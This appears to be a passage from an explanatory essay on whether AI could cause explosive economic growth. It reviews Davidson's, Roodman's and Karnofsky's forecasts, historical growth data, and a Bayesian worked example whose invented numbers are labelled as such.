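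Roodman's model gives an 80 per cent chance that explosive growth begins between 2034 and 2065, and Davidson's version widens that range to 2035–2870. When he also gave older figures less weight, his median date moved to about 2090, and growth never became explosive in 15 per cent of simulations. Davidson doesn't take the precise numbers seriously. The method assumes that growth will keep rising with output as it did in the past, without explaining what caused the rise.

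He also refitted Roodman's model to shorter series. The model still gave a better than even chance of explosive growth by 2100 when the data began in 1300, but not when they began in 1600. Such an extrapolation therefore depends less on the ancient figures than on the rise in growth between 1300 and 1900, for which the evidence is better.

Davidson also compared the recent pause in acceleration with earlier ones. Output rose only 1.7-fold during the slow centuries between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, but it has risen 10- to 15-fold in the leading economies since about 1900. This suggests that the recent pause has a lasting cause and isn't just bad luck.

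### Why did growth stop accelerating?

The fall in births is the best candidate, partly because its timing fits both in the richer countries in the late nineteenth century and in the world as a whole around 1970. The two cases are not independent, since the world total includes the rich countries, and the second also coincides with the end of the post-war boom.

Another possibility is that research became harder. Davidson thinks growth would have continued to accelerate anyway if population had kept responding to output. That requires r to be above the land share, and the modern estimate of r is only just above the English land share in 1860. The fall in births may therefore have ended only a weak acceleration in England.

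### How fast can an economy grow?

Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the fastest long-run growth on record is about 3 per cent a year, close to the fastest population growth. Semi-endogenous theory predicts roughly this. If population grows by 2.1 per cent a year, the world's peak rate, and r is a third, technology adds about 0.7 percentage points and output grows by 2.8 per cent.

The match is loose, however. American output grew by about 4 per cent a year in the 1870s, when population grew by a little over 2 per cent, and much of the later growth in income came from one-off gains such as schooling. An exogenous model fits equally well if the modeller chooses the right growth rate. If workforce growth set the limit, factories that build AI workers could raise that limit a great deal. But the limit may instead reflect how quickly people can learn new methods, put up buildings and agree on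 rules, in which case AI would raise it much less.

China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year between 1979 and 2018, which multiplied output about 34-fold. Davidson notes that explosive growth, at 30 per cent a year, would be only about three times as fast. Because China could copy existing technology, its growth is weak evidence of how fast new ideas can arrive, but better evidence of how fast a large society can build, move and retrain. Output doubles every seven or eight years at China's rate, but every two years and eight months at 30 per cent, which is less time than many large construction projects take.

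Davidson also mentions that companies run by people sometimes grow by 30 per cent a year, and that bacteria can double in ten minutes. Neither comparison helps much, because a fast-growing company can hire workers and buy materials from the rest of the economy, and bacteria in a laboratory have all the food they need.

Faster growth should show up in parts of an economy before it affects the whole. Manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the industrial revolution had a noticeable effect on total output. Davidson reports that the economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for early signs of this kind in American data. Five gave no sign of an approaching explosion, and the other two pointed to one around 2100. Davidson therefore lowered his odds of explosive growth before 2040 but hardly changed them for the second half of the century. Nordhaus's data stop in 2014,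 so they miss the recent growth of AI.

### A worked example

A short calculation shows how much the choice of historical model affects a forecast. Numbers without a cited source are invented.

Suppose a forecaster initially thinks three accounts of past growth are equally likely: smooth acceleration, separate jumps, and unified growth theory, in which acceleration ended because births fell. She then decides that the historical record is three times as probable under separate jumps as under either of the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each account by the probability of the record under that account, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. Her probabilities become 20 per cent for smooth acceleration, 60 per cent for separate jumps and 20 per cent for unified growth theory.

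| Account of the past | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of explosive growth by 2100 if AI labour arrives by 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration | 33% | 20% | 65% |
| Separate jumps | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| Unified growth theory | 33% | 20% | 60% |

The figures in the last column are similar because most growth models predict faster growth once firms can build workers. Their average is 58 per cent with the first set of weights and 55 per cent with the second.

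She also needs the probability that such AI arrives in time. Davidson puts it at about 45 per cent, and gives explosive growth a 2 per cent chance without it. The overall forecast is then

0.45 × 55% + 0.55 × 2% = 26%,

compared with 27 per cent before she looked at the record. If the record had favoured jumps by 30 to 1, the forecast would still have been 24 per cent.

Changing the probability of AI labour has a much larger effect. The four values below come from Davidson's report. The lowest is his estimate from the history of other technologies. The two highest are his colleague Ajeya Cotra's best guess and high-end estimate, which she based on when enough computing power would become affordable.

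| Chance of AI labour by 2080 | Overall chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 15% | 10% |
| 45% | 26% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 90% | 50% |

History matters more if the accounts disagree about what happens after automation. Suppose we replace unified growth theory with a theory in which some other limit ended the acceleration and would also restrain an automated economy. Under this theory, explosive growth has only a 5 per cent chance even with AI labour. If we weight the theories equally, the overall forecast probability of explosive growth is 19 per cent. If the evidence favours this theory by 3 to 1 over each of the others, the forecast falls to 13 per cent. Evidence about why growth stopped accelerating is therefore more useful to a forecaster than evidence about whether ancient growth was smooth.

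### Davidson's three readings

Davidson describes three stories about the historical record. The standard story extends the steady 2 per cent growth of income per person in the leading economies, and includes forecasts that growth will slow. The explosive growth story extends the acceleration of world output over ten thousand years. In the ignorance story, we understand neither pattern well enough to trust it, so we should neither rule out nor confidently expect another rise in growth.

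Based on the two trends alone, he would trust the standard story more for the near future, because its data are recent and reliable, and give the explosive story more weight over longer periods. The methods behind the standard story reveal little about whether the trend will break. In two statistical forecasts based on data from after 1900, explosive growth would be more than 25 standard deviations from the average, mostly because the forecasts assume a constant long-run growth rate.

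A survey of experts is stronger evidence for the standard story, because experts can allow for a break in the trend. In a 2018 survey, they expected income per person to grow by about 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, and none gave average growth above 6 per cent even a 10 per cent chance. But the organisers showed them only twentieth-century growth rates and did not mention AI. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10.

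Davidson relies mainly on theories like Jones's, and puts about 80 per cent on theories in which ideas drive growth. He raises that to 90 per cent because some other models also predict an explosion, then lowers it to 80 because all the models might fail in an economy that no longer needs human labour. He estimates a 60 per cent chance of explosive growth if AI can replace workers in time, after allowing a 25 per cent chance that an unforeseen bottleneck prevents it. Multiplying the 60 per cent by his 45 per cent chance of such AI, and adding a little for other causes, gives about 30 per cent overall by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30 per cent as his estimate if advanced AI arrives, but his appendix gives it as the overall figure.

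He assigns the remaining probability as follows: about 8 per cent to a smaller rise in growth, 25 per cent to growth continuing at roughly its recent rate, and 40 per cent to slower growth. The figures are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than 100. Here he defines explosive growth as income per person growing by more than 30 per cent a year for over ten years, which would make people at least 14 times richer. He warns that on a different day his overall figure might be anywhere from 15 to 60 per cent.

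### If the accelerating picture is wrong

Karnofsky argued that the coming century could be the most important in history, partly because long-run growth seemed to be accelerating. In his note on Cold Takes, he says that if better data showed separate growth modes instead, he would have to drop the extrapolation to infinite output this century. He expects that a replacement based on Hanson's modes would also show a good chance of dramatic acceleration, perhaps delayed into the next century.

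His main argument, that machines able to do research and other work could set off a feedback loop, comes from growth theory and would survive. But he would be somewhat less confident in the loop, because he also used the historical fit to support it. He also argues against demanding exceptionally strong evidence for forecasts that break with steady growth. Either picture of the past supports this, since growth has changed greatly before in both, though he thinks the argument would be a little weaker with separate modes. He allows that perfect data might show a mixture of the two.

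Karnofsky is right that the argument still holds, but his case for a replacement extrapolation is weaker. Unless Hanson's jumps follow a regular pattern, they show that growth can change but give no reason to expect a change this century.

How much confidence someone should lose in the theory because of bad ancient data depends on why they believed it. Some forecasters treat the long record as the main confirmation that more people produce more ideas, so bad ancient data are a serious problem for them. Others already believed it before looking at ancient figures, because people can share an idea without using it up, more people can specialise, and modern research visibly improves technology. For them, discarding every estimate from before 1500 changes little, but the long record then adds no support to a forecast about AI. Erdil and Besiroglu come close to this second position. They find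 the basic argument persuasive even if it turns out to describe economic history badly, but they give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than numbers of people.

The second position is easier to defend because the ancient figures are so poor. The forecast depends on whether an AI system would add to the stock of ideas as a person does, and we can't learn that from those figures or from Kremer's isolated regions.

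### Have the forecasters changed their minds?

Davidson does not appear to have restated his overall odds since 2021, and Karnofsky does not appear to have revised his note. Davidson's later work concentrates on whether AI could speed up its own development. It includes a September 2026 article, listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, on why shortages of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. The estimates of when AI could replace workers are the most dated part of Davidson's calculation and, as the worked example shows, the part that matters most.

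Modellers at Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review, have changed their views slightly. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the group's new model of automation produces surges in growth more easily than expected, and they argue for moderate optimism. The change comes from modelling how AI would automate work, not from new evidence about the past.

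Growth forecasts for the next decade differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out scenarios based on several of them. One follows the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates imply that AI will add about 1.25 per cent to output in total over ten years. Another follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of this decade. Both men know that growth has been steady for a century, but they disagree about how much work AI will soon be able to do.
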